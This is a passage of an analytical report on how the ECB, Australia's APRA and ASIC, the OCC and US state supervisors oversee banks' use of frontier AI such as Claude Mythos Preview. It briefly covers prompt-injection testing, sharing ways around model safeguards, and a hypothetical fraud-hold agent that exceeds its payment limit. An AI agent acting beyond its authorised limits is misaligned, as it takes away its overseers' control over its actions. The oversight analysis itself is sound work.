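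The banks also started with unequal knowledge. Pape reports in *ECB tells banks* that the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley had the same deadline as European banks. JPMorgan had been using Mythos Preview since April and may have been able to tell its subsidiary which defences had worked. A Portuguese or Greek bank had to infer this from published material.

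The European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate national supervisors of banking, insurance and securities markets, supported the ESRB's warning in July and said they were working on common expectations, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). They later issued a joint statement, which matters most for insurers because the ECB does not supervise them. Cyprus Mail reports that the authorities want firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of their systems, including AI components, and to monitor them continuously instead of at intervals. They also want firms to use AI tools in their security exercises, alongside existing technical capabilities and staff expertise.

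In this account, firms already have staff expertise and should combine it with new tools. The newspaper reports no plan for supervisors to hire or train specialists. The authorities did describe progress in overseeing the technology companies they have designated as critical to EU finance. They have asked relevant companies how they manage AI risks, have begun to add these risks to their examination method, and plan more such examinations in 2027. This work could give supervisors first-hand information that banks cannot obtain, but it would cover frontier models directly only if the developer is on the list of critical companies. Otherwise, the examiners would learn about the models from cloud providers that offer them.

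### What it takes to judge 110 plans

Each bank's plan goes to its Joint Supervisory Team, the ECB and national examiners responsible for that bank. The team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors progress. The ECB will also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

The number of plans is manageable. If an examiner needs three days to read and discuss each plan, 110 plans take 330 working days, or one and a half people for a year. Testing whether banks keep ten promises from each plan, at half a day per promise, would add 550 days. Four people could do all of this in a year, and the ECB can spread the work over many teams. A shortage of the right skills would be harder to overcome.

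Suppose a bank promises to install critical patches on its internet-facing systems within 72 hours, down from two weeks. To judge this promise, an examiner has to know how quickly attackers can exploit the flaw that a new patch fixes. A patch reveals which part of the program was faulty, and the ESRB writes that current models can reportedly use this to build a working exploit in well under a day. An examiner can therefore conclude from published documents that the bank would be exposed for at least two days and would need other protection, such as blocking outside access to the system until it is patched.

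The examiner also has to find out whether the bank can keep its promise. That requires the bank's list of systems, its record of past patches and evidence that it can test updates properly at short notice, since a badly tested update can bring down a payment system. Reviewing this material takes normal inspection skills, which the ECB has.

Comparing banks is harder. Buch set no numerical targets and offered her specific actions "for consideration". One bank may count its 72 hours from when the vendor publishes a patch, while another counts from when its own staff rate the flaw as critical. If that rating takes four days, the second bank's 72 hours end a week after the patch is published. The ECB needs a common definition before it can tell which banks are slow.

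Examiners need specialist knowledge of AI when a bank plans to rely on AI for its defence. If the bank wants a frontier model to search its code for flaws, an examiner should ask how many known flaws the model found in a trial, how many false alarms it raised, and what the bank would do if the developer withdrew the model. An examiner without experience of such trials may accept a demonstration in which the model found five flaws, without asking how many it missed. Access to the model would help examiners learn this, though a team could learn a great deal by practising on a publicly available one.

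To save the banks time, the ECB also postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027, so its teams have to start judging the plans without that year's answers. This seems a reasonable trade-off if the teams already know the banks well. It is less suitable for the comparison across banks, which depends on all of them having answered the same questions.

The deadline was fairly late. The UK Institute roughly estimates that open-source models lag four to seven months behind the leading models, so they could have given attackers something similar to Mythos Preview, without safeguards, between August and November 2026. Many banks may therefore have finished their plans around the time they needed to have already carried them out.

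### Since the deadline

The ECB's Financial Stability Review of 16 November reported that malicious acts caused a relatively small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026. About a fifth of cyber incidents began at outside providers, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). The period to September 2026 includes only the first months after the Mythos announcement, so it is too early to be reassured by these figures.

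The ECB addresses access most clearly in the same review, where it observes that large technology providers often have "privileged access" to the most capable models and the expertise to use them. A small bank can therefore benefit indirectly by moving its systems to a provider that uses a frontier model. But the bank then depends more on a company that is probably based outside the EU, and it still cannot check how well the provider uses the model. On the same day, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić said that financial firms may face higher costs and tighter restrictions than attackers when they use AI, as AWP reported in *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI*.

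On 19 November, the ECB published the results of its annual review of 108 large banks. It found shortcomings in cybersecurity, the management of outside providers or technology controls at 92% of them (about 99 banks), according to Bentzien (2026) in *EZB*. Nearly three quarters received poor supervisory scores, as Walker (2026) reported in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. The results show that ECB examiners can find ordinary weaknesses. They also make the action plans more urgent, because Buch had told banks in July to fix open findings without delay. The 92% figure combines minor and serious shortcomings in three fields, so it does not measure how many banks a frontier model could break into.

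Reuters reports in *EZB* (2026) that Buch said at the presentation of the review that the ECB follows up more intensively when a bank's failings are more serious. The press reports on the review don't give the number of banks that met the October deadline or describe the quality of their plans. Buch's letter didn't set a date for comparing the plans.

### Poorer countries

Fourteen countries joined Glasswing in June, and all but India are in the World Bank's high-income group. The IMF's economists argue that emerging and developing economies nevertheless share much of the exposure, because their banks run the same operating systems, cloud services and open-source software as banks in rich countries. Adrian and colleagues say these economies often lack money for defence, supervisory capacity and access to the best defensive tools.

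Fixes found by Glasswing members protect these banks only once the banks install them. Suppose a member finds a flaw in a widely used database and the vendor publishes a patch on a Monday. By Tuesday, an attacker with a capable model may have worked out how to exploit the flaw on unpatched systems. A bank that installs patches overnight is safer than before, but one that installs them monthly could spend four weeks exposed to a flaw that attackers may not have known about before the patch. The programme can therefore temporarily increase the danger for institutions that are slow to install patches, even as it improves the software they use.

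Adrian and colleagues expect patching to be slower in poorer countries because of limited staff and weaker basic security. Many banks there also buy custom software from small vendors, who take longer to repair it. Adrian and colleagues think custom software also offers some protection, since AI is less effective against it. But they also warn that advanced models can attack specialised code that few human attackers understand. If so, custom software will protect banks much less as models improve, and it will still be slow to repair.

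The IMF proposes training for authorities, rules that suit the size of the institution, and practical guidance, all of which would help even without access to a restricted model. A supervisor in a poorer country would probably gain more from getting its banks to patch their software weekly instead of monthly than from running Mythos. But it would still need someone to tell it when a new model has made weekly patching too slow, and the IMF warns that benchmarks can stop being informative as models improve.

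### Whether restricting access was justified

Anthropic argues that defenders should have the model first because the same ability serves both attackers and defenders. The rise in Firefox fixes suggests that the head start was useful. There is also an economic argument for giving the model to companies that maintain shared software. A company that searches for flaws bears the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to other users, so companies tend to search too little. Aldasoro and colleagues use this argument to support coordinated searches, and Glasswing is one way of organising them.

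Critics have accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. As evidence, Crisanto and colleagues cite a word count in which Anthropic reportedly used "risk" 336 times in its 2026 publications and OpenAI used it 30 times in its own. This is weak evidence, since a company that publishes more about safety will use the word more often. The Institute's results are a better answer to the accusation, because they confirm that the model was more capable than its predecessors.

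The complaint about concentration is stronger. Adrian and colleagues warn that advanced defensive ability may remain with a few countries and institutions, and the ESRB makes the same point about the EU. Besides getting repaired software, members of Glasswing learn how the model behaves, which defences slow it down and how many people it takes to deal with its findings. A bank outside the programme does not get this experience by installing a patch. A private company chose the members, and a government then decided which of them could continue. Neither had to consider whether a Portuguese bank or its supervisor could judge the risk.

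Within weeks, OpenAI offered the public a similar model, GPT-5.5. Anthropic's restriction could therefore hold back the general spread of these abilities only briefly, though OpenAI's safeguards still made misuse harder. Institutions outside Glasswing also could not blame their lack of knowledge on Anthropic for long, because those with testers could start work on GPT-5.5.

The danger of misuse is a good reason not to give an unrestricted model to thousands of banks, but a much weaker reason to exclude supervisors, since a single European testing team would add few users. Each additional user would still create another opportunity for a leak or theft, and the ESRB expects attackers to obtain such models eventually by these or other means. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that operators of important financial infrastructure take part in testing new models before release and that institutions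 share their assessments, which would inform many more institutions than had access to the model.

An authority with nobody to run such tests would benefit less from access to the model than from a published evaluation that simulates a bank, with a large network and defenders who respond to the attack. The UK Institute's simulation had neither, so the ECB could not use the results to estimate how long a typical bank would withstand an attack.

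## Australia's review of large banks, insurers and pension funds

In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) questioned a group of large banks, insurers and superannuation trustees (the companies that run the country's pension funds) about how they use AI and manage its risks. On 30 April 2026, it published its observations in a letter to every firm it supervises. APRA (2026) concluded that governance, risk management and assurance (checks on whether a firm's controls work) were not keeping pace with the adoption of AI. This is a supervisor's assessment, whereas most survey evidence about firms comes from people describing their own employers.

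### Eleven large firms

In a speech that APRA published in June, APRA member Therese McCarthy Hockey later said the review covered 11 firms and called them "representative". They can represent only large firms, since the letter describes them as a sample of the largest. APRA did not name them, and it reports its findings as "many", "some" or "few" without giving counts, so "many boards" could mean six or ten. Even if APRA had picked the firms at random and eight of the 11 boards had a problem, the share among similar firms could be anywhere from about 40% to 94%. The review is therefore good evidence that the problems are common among large firms, but it does not show how common. It also cannot show whether banks do better than insurers, because it covered perhaps three or four firms from each industry.

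The review contains no direct evidence about small firms. They have fewer specialists but do not necessarily do worse, because many also use less AI and so have fewer opportunities to make mistakes. APRA sent them the letter so that they could learn from the larger firms' mistakes.

The review also took place before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and it covered all kinds of AI. The findings probably apply to frontier models too, because a board that cannot question a claims-sorting tool is unlikely to do better with a more capable and less familiar system.

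APRA does not report testing the firms' models, and it could reach most of its conclusions without doing so. An examiner can learn from a contract whether the vendor must give notice of a new model version, and from a board paper whether any of the figures came from someone other than the vendor.

### Boards that rely on vendor presentations

APRA found that boards were keen on the benefits of AI, especially for productivity and customer service, but that many were "still developing the technical literacy" they needed to challenge management about the risks. In its press release of the same day, APRA (2026) wrote more bluntly that many boards "lack" this literacy. APRA also found that boards relied too much on vendor presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations.

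Suppose the board of a home insurer has to decide whether an AI agent should sort claims after storms. The agent reads each claim and sends the urgent ones, such as one for a house that has lost its roof, to a claims handler the same day. The rest wait about two weeks. The vendor reports in its presentation that the agent agreed with experienced handlers on 94% of 5,000 past claims and would cut the cost of sorting by 60%. Management repeats both figures in a two-page summary and recommends approval.

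Even with 94% agreement, the agent may have missed most of the urgent claims. If handlers marked only 200 of the 5,000 claims as urgent, a program that put every claim in the slow queue would have agreed with them on 4,800 claims, or 96%. The agent disagreed with the handlers on 300 claims, which could include 10 of the urgent ones or 150. If it missed 150, three quarters of the families with the worst damage would have waited two weeks. A director cannot tell from the presentation or the summary how many urgent claims the agent missed.

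A conscientious director might ask whether 94% is good enough. Management has only the vendor's evidence, so it answers that two human handlers agree with each other only 92% of the time. This reassures the board, and it moves on to the vote. The minutes will show that a director asked about the figure and management answered, but the answer was just more of the vendor's evidence. The directors have the influence to stop the project and every reason to avoid a scandal over storm victims, but they don't know that a more important number is missing.

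This can happen without anyone being dishonest. The vendor picks the results that help to sell its product, and managers who want the project then shorten them. They may leave out a footnote explaining that the insurance claims used in the test came from a year without a major storm, or that the vendor tested an earlier version of the model. Directors who see only the summary can't tell that these details are missing.

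A director can do better without knowing how a language model works. It is enough to know that an average can hide rare but serious errors, that the agent can give the same claim different answers on different days, and that the vendor can replace the model. The director could then ask the insurer's staff to run 200 past urgent claims through the agent twice and count how many it misses. The board could also ask how staff would sort claims by hand if the agent failed during a cyclone. In *AI governance*, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin similarly takes the regulators to mean that board members need not become technical experts but must know enough to challenge management.

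APRA expects boards, at a minimum, to understand AI well enough to set strategy and challenge management. It also expects them to oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite, with monitoring that covers vendors and clear triggers for action when a system does not work as expected. In the storm claims example, the insurer could return sorting to human handlers if weekly checks find that the agent missed more than one urgent claim in 50.

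Boards also rely on summaries to oversee credit models, which directors don't rerun themselves. But those summaries usually include the conclusions of the bank's own validators, who do not work for the vendor and can reject the model. APRA found that this kind of internal check was often weak for AI.

### Risk and audit teams without the skills

APRA said many internal audit and risk functions lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, especially agents, automated decisions and AI-written code. Their checks often came after a system was in use. These weaknesses may be a bigger problem than the boards' lack of AI literacy. At the home insurer, a well-trained director would ask the risk function to test the agent on urgent claims, but if nobody there can design the test, the board still has to rely on the vendor's presentation.

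APRA also criticised firms for relying on samples and point-in-time checks, which work poorly for a model that changes. Few firms validated or monitored their models continuously. A hypothetical bank chatbot answers 3,000 customer questions a day. In March, internal audit grades a sample and finds that 1% of the answers are wrong. In April, the vendor updates the model and the error rate rises to 4%. If the next audit is 60 days after the update, customers will have received 7,200 wrong answers by then, instead of 1,800 at the old rate.

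If bank staff graded 50 answers every day, they could expect to find about 14 errors in a week after the update, compared with three or four before it, and would probably notice the increase. The graders would need to know the bank's products but little about AI, so a firm without specialists could start this monitoring quickly. Daily grading still relies on samples, which suggests that the main weakness is how rarely firms take them.

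APRA expects risk and audit functions to have the technical ability and tools to assess AI, including agents, independently. It wants firms to use recognised control frameworks, assess systems before deployment and monitor them continuously afterwards, with more effort for more critical uses. It also wants a single assessment covering cybersecurity, data, model performance, resilience, privacy and the treatment of customers. Many firms had split this work between departments. In such a firm, for example, the security team may approve a chatbot because it leaks no data, and the legal team may approve it because it carries a disclaimer, but no team checks whether its answers are right.

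### AI as "just another technology"

Most of the firms accepted that existing standards applied to AI, but few had turned them into working governance. APRA saw a tendency to treat AI risk as "just another technology". As a result, firms had weak controls over how models behaved after deployment, how they changed and how they were retired.

APRA says firms overlooked differences between AI and ordinary software, including bias, privacy and adaptive behaviour. A bank can expect an ordinary loan calculator to keep giving the same answers unless someone changes the code. The bank's release checklist for such software covers security, access rights, reliability and a set of calculations with known answers. An AI system that reads loan applications could pass all of these checks and still misread irregular income more often than a salary. The bank would not find out unless it compared error rates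 for self-employed and salaried applicants.

The regulator expects firms to keep an inventory of AI tools and uses, and to name an owner for each stage of a tool's life, from design to retirement. It also expects them to involve people in high-risk decisions and to train staff on the limits and misuse of AI.

APRA's standards make no special provision for AI, and APRA proposed no additional requirements in April. In June, McCarthy Hockey told boards to think about AI in the same way as any other critical dependency, according to the text APRA published. That comparison fits the loss of access to a model, which is much like losing any other important supplier, but a fluent wrong answer has no close equivalent in ordinary software. Because the standards are general, firms have to work out for themselves what they require of a model that drafts letters or approves claims.

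The law firm Clayton Utz argues in *APRA's AI letter* that APRA's letter narrows this gap because its expectations are "testable" and provide a yardstick for supervision. This is true of some of the expectations. An examiner can quickly establish whether a firm has an inventory, and can check whether it is complete by comparing it with a sample of known AI tools. It is much harder to test whether a board has "sufficient understanding", and the letter contains no measure of it.

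### Security and suppliers

Firms were struggling to adapt their security practices to AI-related threats. APRA lists prompt injection, data leaks and the manipulation of agents among the common routes of attack. Firms had not yet adjusted their access controls for agents. For example, if an agent pays invoices under an employee's login, it has all of that employee's permissions, and the records may not show which of them made a payment. AI-assisted programming also produced software changes so quickly that it strained firms' release controls.

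Some staff used AI tools outside the approved controls. Firms could have blocked the tools, but in many cases they relied on written policies or found out about the use afterwards. APRA expects strict control of powerful accounts, prompt patching, security tests of AI-generated code and a workable fallback wherever AI supports a critical operation.

Some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses of AI. Few had robust contingency plans or had tested a switch to another provider. APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notices or changes in data handling. This is consistent with the survey evidence on poor vendor documentation. AI built into other software was even harder to assess, because firms often could not see which model it used or how the developer had trained it.

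APRA wants firms to map the whole supply chain, including their vendors' own suppliers, and to get enough information to understand a model's behaviour and any material changes. A mid-sized insurer cannot easily do this alone. APRA said its plans for supervising AI would include contact with AI suppliers, which may produce information that single firms cannot get.

### The June speech and the roundtables

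McCarthy Hockey gave her speech at a risk conference in Melbourne on 24 June, according to APRA's *AFIA Risk Summit* (2026). This was 12 days after the US restricted Anthropic's models. In the speech, APRA called frontier AI a "sovereign access risk" because a foreign government's decision can disrupt an Australian bank that relies on a single offshore model. The exposure goes well beyond AI developers because 80 of the top 100 service providers are offshore, according to Recamara (2026) in *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks*.

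She suggested that boards ask what the firm uses the AI for, how important it is, who controls access, where the provider hosts it, what data it handles, what happens if the provider withdraws it, and what the fallback is. Directors without AI training can understand the answers. But the questions are about dependence on the model, and asking them would not have revealed how many urgent claims the storm agent missed.

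To assess the threat, APRA drew on Australian and allied security agencies and on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos. These bodies are better sources than a vendor because they have no product to sell. But the speech mentions no testing by APRA itself, so APRA was also relying on others' conclusions.

McCarthy Hockey expected the largest Australian firms to get early access to frontier models and to share what they learned with competitors and suppliers, including the models' limitations and ways around their safeguards. Some big institutions had already offered technical help to smaller ones. She warned firms not to wait for access before improving their security, and not to assume that access would make them resilient.

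APRA organised a series of roundtables with the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial markets. Nine meetings in June and July brought together more than 600 people from over 380 organisations, including service providers as well as financial firms. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) summarises what they said. Participants reported that boards had become more engaged, and that for many the turning point was Anthropic's own blog post about Mythos. They saw promise in using AI for defence, but said that few firms could yet deploy it at scale with proper controls and measurable results.

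The roundtables averaged more than 60 people each, so they were better suited to sharing experience than to finding out which boards could challenge management. Unlike the review of 11 firms, they produced no supervisory judgement of the participants.

### Nine questions for boards

The paper ends with nine questions, which APRA (2026) called a "preparedness checklist" for boards and executives in its press release of 27 August. The two regulators present the questions as examples of what participants thought boards should ask. This gives the questions a weaker status than regulatory expectations, although *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, describes the paper as a single statement of the regulators' expectations. In the table, "yes" means an experienced director could judge the answer from ordinary company documents.

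| Question, in short | Can a director without AI training judge the answer? | What the director needs |
|---|---|---|
| Has the firm made key shutdown, escalation, recovery and communication decisions in advance? | Yes | The incident plan |
| Has it tested those decisions under pressure? | Yes | The report of a crisis exercise |
| Can it find and repair critical flaws quickly enough? | Partly | Repair times, and an expert view of how fast attackers are |
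| Has it tested recovery against faster attacks? | Partly | Test results, and the same expert view |
| Are its AI security tools governed, reliable and under human oversight? | Only governance and oversight | A trial showing missed flaws and false alarms |
| Does it know which providers support critical operations? | Mostly | A map of providers, including models inside other software |
| What happens if a common provider fails? | Yes | Results of a fallback test |
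| Does it contribute to industry work on shared risks? | Yes | A record of forums and exercises |
| Does it manage legal and competition obstacles to that work? | Yes | Legal advice |

An untrained director can therefore judge five of the nine answers and part of the other four. A single term usually makes those four hard to judge fully. If management cuts the time it takes to repair critical flaws from 30 days to ten, the director can see the improvement but not whether the repairs are happening "quickly enough", and management may not volunteer how fast attackers are. The director would have similar difficulty judging whether the AI security tools are "reliable".

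The checklist mainly covers attacks and outages. Apart from the question about security tools, it does not cover how the firm's own AI behaves, which APRA had criticised boards in April for neglecting. The home insurer's directors could answer all nine questions well and still approve the storm agent based on the 94% figure. They would also need to ask who other than the vendor has tested it on the insurer's own cases, and what the system got wrong. Any director could understand the answer if nobody had tested it.

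Some of the suggested evidence is also easy to produce. APRA and ASIC would accept signs that frontier AI has influenced governance, risk appetite or investment decisions, and a paragraph in the board minutes might be enough. The Actuaries Institute, the professional body for Australian actuaries, and the university UTS criticised this kind of compliance in a report, according to *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance* (Martin, 2026). They also found that AI governance in financial services was lagging and proposed a practical risk framework.

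### Follow-up and enforcement

In an April letter, APRA threatened stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that fail to control AI risks. MinterEllison, in *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management*, says intervention or enforcement will "inevitably" follow if boards, executives and the three lines of defence do not learn how AI changes a firm's risks. The consultancy EY was similarly emphatic in *APRA's AI governance wake-up call for financial services leaders*. Both sell advice to the firms APRA regulates, so they have some interest in making the letter sound urgent.

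APRA's *Opening Statement to Senate Economics Legislation Committee* (2026), from June, lists extra capital requirements, licence conditions and the disqualification of an individual, but does not describe any of these actions as a response to poor control of AI. The five pension trustees it names had failings in how they governed investments. APRA also told the senators that it was increasing its scrutiny of AI governance and suppliers.

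In its corporate plan for the year from July 2026, APRA says it will question firms more often and in more depth about AI and cyber risks, and that it expects them to be able to readily show how they manage both. It also intends to finalise new governance requirements for boards and senior leaders by the end of 2026, to take effect from early 2028. The plan does not link these requirements to AI literacy.

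APRA will do this with a budgeted headcount of 900, down from 907, and a budget of A$278 million, down 1%. It wants to become an "AI-enabled regulator" that itself uses the technology to identify risks earlier, but the plan does not specify how many of the 900 should be able to assess a firm's models.

In November, APRA's chair, John Lonsdale, said that large financial institutions were not yet adequately prepared for AI-related risks, according to UA.News' *Australia's regulator to conduct AI risk stress tests*, which relays a report by ABC News Australia. In 2027, APRA will include AI-driven disruption in a stress test for the first time. To model the failure of a developer or cloud provider, it will need to know which firms depend on the same one. It plans to formalise its collection of data on important service providers by mid-2027.

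## How bank examiners in the United States are told to examine AI

In November 2026, the OCC, which supervises national banks, addressed its guidance on AI to its own examiners, whereas APRA's letter went to the firms it supervises. Most bank examiners are generalists who may review loan files one week and vendor contracts the next. The OCC's guidance, and a guide that state supervisors published in September, have to enable these generalists to examine a product built on a frontier model.

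### What federal guidance left out

On 17 April 2026, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued guidance on model risk that excluded generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). The guidance still covered older kinds of AI, such as statistical models that estimate the chance of fraud. A bank with a fraud model and a customer chatbot therefore had current federal guidance on validating the fraud model but not the chatbot.

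Another gap is that the definition of a model excludes software that follows fixed rules with no basis in statistical, economic or financial theory. For example, it does not cover a program that releases a suspicious payment whenever the customer answers "yes" to a text message, even though that program moves money.

The agencies say that, even where the guidance applies, failing to follow it will not lead to supervisory criticism. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including AI agents.

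By October, the three agencies were asking banks about the uses they had left out in April. Reuters reported their questions in an article that ran as Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They asked large, mid-size and smaller banks:

- whether they use Chinese-developed technology
- whether they use agents in cyber defence to find, rank and respond to threats
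- what limits they place on agents, and what stops an agent from exceeding its authority
- how they monitor and approve an agent's actions, and whether people still take part in key decisions
- whether they can trace and audit an agent's decisions
- how they would shut down an autonomous system

Reuters relied on unnamed sources and the agencies declined to comment, so the list may be incomplete. The sources said the agencies were still gathering information and were not yet telling banks what to do.

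An examiner can check several of the answers without knowing how a language model works. If a bank says it can stop an agent within five minutes, the examiner can ask when staff last tried it and who took over the agent's work. The answer about Chinese technology is harder to check. A bank might buy software from an American vendor without knowing that it contains a Chinese model, and would honestly answer "no".

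### Six pillars and 16 components

On 4 November, three weeks after the Reuters report, the OCC issued its framework. The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The OCC, which calls AI "super intelligence", used AI to help prepare the document, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it (OCC, 2026).

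The framework has 16 components in six pillars. Human review and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars. The OCC distinguishes having a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from having a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in.

An agent that checks suspicious payments can illustrate the pillars. When a bank's software flags a payment as suspicious, the bank holds the money until someone has checked the payment. Suppose a bank gives this job to a simple agent, which texts the customer and releases the payment if the customer confirms it, has paid the same recipient before, and is sending less than $5,000. The questions in the last column are examples for this agent and do not come from the OCC.

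| Pillar | Components | A question about the fraud-hold agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | Which payments may it release? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What does a customer lose if it releases a fraudulent payment? |
| Control | Human review, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | What else could it do with the login it uses? |
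| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human review, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency | Who sees the number of wrong releases, and how soon? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can staff stop it and clear the holds by hand? |
| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | Who other than the vendor has tested it? |

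A generalist can ask all of these questions and judge many of the answers. For example, if the agent releases a genuine payment of $6,000, it has exceeded its limit, although the customer is happy and nobody loses money. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) notes that the OCC may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. An examiner can find such cases just by comparing the agent's log with its written limits.

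The framework also warns about systems that keep running normally while doing the wrong thing. The fraud-hold agent could release stolen money while the bank's technology dashboard showed no fault. National Law Review (2026) lists the safeguards the OCC suggests for agents, including an off switch and limits on how many actions an agent can take in a given time. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says monitoring should cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. An examiner who followed this advice would ask about the urgent claims in the storm claims example, not just the 94% agreement.

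A generalist examiner is most likely to need help with testing. The framework mentions attacks by testers who try to make a system misbehave, and tests in which one language model grades another's output. Suppose a vendor reports that it tried 50 prompt injections on a customer-service agent and none worked. An examiner might record this as a pass, even though 50 attempts are too few to rule out an occasional success and criminals can keep trying, using tricks the vendor did not think of. The framework gives the examiner a reason to ask about the test and a glossary for understanding the answer, but judging whether the 50 attempts were a good test takes someone who has run such tests.

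The OCC's guide for examiners does not bind banks. It tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate risk appetite for it. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that the wording is mostly permissive, describing what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC also says it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, which makes the guide less likely to become a rule in practice. Even so, a bank that knows the examiner's questions will probably prepare answers, and several law firms advise their clients to do so.

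### A drafting assistant and a fraud-hold agent

Examiners look more closely at systems that could do more harm. To help with this, the OCC describes four illustrative tiers, which Crowell & Moring reproduce with the agency's examples. Banks do not have to adopt these tiers.

| Tier | Typical features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly, with high impact and little or no chance of reversal; partly or fully autonomous | Payment agents, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, market access |
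| 2, high | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; a person monitors it | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts, code assistance for changes to internal code or data access |
| 3, moderate | Supports a decision that a person must approve; reversible; limited sensitive data | Summaries for credit memos, agent-assisted research |
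| 4, low | No customer or financial data, no direct action, full human control | Internal productivity tools, general code assistance, employees' general questions |

The same model can move between tiers as its use changes. If a bank's staff use a frontier model to draft internal notes, and it sees no customer data and cannot send anything, it belongs in Tier 4. If a credit officer then starts using it to summarise loan files for credit memos, it moves to Tier 3, because it now handles customers' finances and influences a lending decision. If the bank later lets it send replies to borrowers on its own, it moves up to Tier 2.

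The fraud-hold agent is in Tier 1 from its first day, although it consists of only three rules and a text message. The OCC similarly says that a simple agent that starts transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafting. The factors behind the tiers can conflict. The fraud-hold agent's decisions are easy to explain, because anyone can see which rule led to a release, but hard to reverse, because a thief can move the money on within minutes. There is no mandatory formula for combining the factors, so two examiners could weigh the same facts differently. They would probably agree about this agent, which matches one of the OCC's examples, but less often about a system that the table does not mention.

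The bank might try to bring the agent down a tier by having an employee approve each release. This helps only if the employee has the time, knowledge and authority to refuse. If she has to review 600 releases in a seven-hour day, she has 42 seconds for each. An examiner who finds that she rejected none of 12,000 releases in a month should suspect that she is approving them without reviewing them. The bank could check by adding 20 known frauds to her queue and counting how many she stops. An examiner can suggest this test and understand the result without knowing anything about AI.

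Human approval is also the weak point of the Tier 3 summaries. A credit officer who receives a fluent two-page summary of a 40-page loan file will often not read the file, and then cannot tell what the summary left out. Tier 3 depends on the officer checking the model's work, so the examiner has to find out whether that happens.

Rating each use separately can hide dependence on a vendor. A bank might have 40 tools in Tier 4, all running on one developer's model. None would need much attention alone, but if the developer withdrew the model, most of the bank's staff would lose their tools at once. The OCC says that its framework implies no requirement to add up AI risk across a bank. But it does mention concentration under vendor management and internal reporting, so an examiner who looks beyond the tiers has a reason to ask how much the bank depends on one vendor.

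### When a weakness becomes a formal finding

An examiner who finds a serious weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank must correct. The OCC and the FDIC narrowed the grounds for such findings by rule on 2 November 2026, two days before the framework appeared. According to Crowell & Moring, the examiner now needs either a violation of a banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets the rule's criteria for material financial risk. Neither a possible future violation nor a departure from the framework is enough by itself. The OCC had announced matching changes to its examiners' manuals in August, according to Independent Banker's *OCC announces additional updates focusing on material risks* (2026).

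Suppose the fraud-hold agent at a small bank wrongly releases two payments a month, of $2,000 each, and the bank keeps no usable log of the agent's decisions. Losses of $48,000 a year are probably not a material financial risk for a bank that earns $4 million. If the bank refuses refunds that the law requires, the examiner can cite an actual violation. If the bank pays them promptly, the examiner can raise the missing log as a concern but may have no grounds for a formal finding. A formal finding would be easier to justify if the agent could release payments large enough to threaten the bank, because the financial-risk criteria can apply before any loss occurs.

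Examiners therefore received more detailed questions about AI in the same week that it became harder for them to make formal demands based on the answers. There is a reasonable argument for the higher threshold, since examiners who write up every missing document can distract a bank from more serious risks. But much of the framework concerns early signs of trouble, such as poor records or untested shutdown procedures, which banks can now more easily put off fixing.

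### The state examiners' guide

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, measured by number rather than assets, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The OCC supervises many of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase, because they have national charters. State-chartered banks also have a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

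The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) released its guide on 16 September. National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026) describes the guide's parts. A core guide contains questions for deciding how much to examine, a list of documents to request, and procedures for reviewing governance, the inventory of AI uses, and generative AI. A work program gives more detailed instructions. Supplements for non-bank firms, such as mortgage lenders, cover vendors, model risk and consumer protection. An optional worksheet helps examiners rate a single use of AI and decide whether it needs a closer look.

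The core guide also directs examiners to further procedures depending on what they find, which suits generalists. In a hypothetical case, the president of a state-chartered bank with $400 million in assets tells the examiner that the bank does not use AI. The examiner asks what software the bank uses to detect fraud and requests the vendor's contract and recent update notices. One notice announces an AI agent that releases holds. The examiner can use the worksheet to rate the agent and turn to the procedures for vendors. If the examiner had found only that two employees use a chatbot to tidy up internal notes, the examiner could have checked that the bank has a policy on customer data and moved on.

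Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026) adds that the guide includes sample uses with risk profiles, and specific guidance on agents and on AI from outside vendors. The samples are especially useful to an examiner who has never seen an agent at work, but examiners may recognise the uses on the list more readily than new ones.

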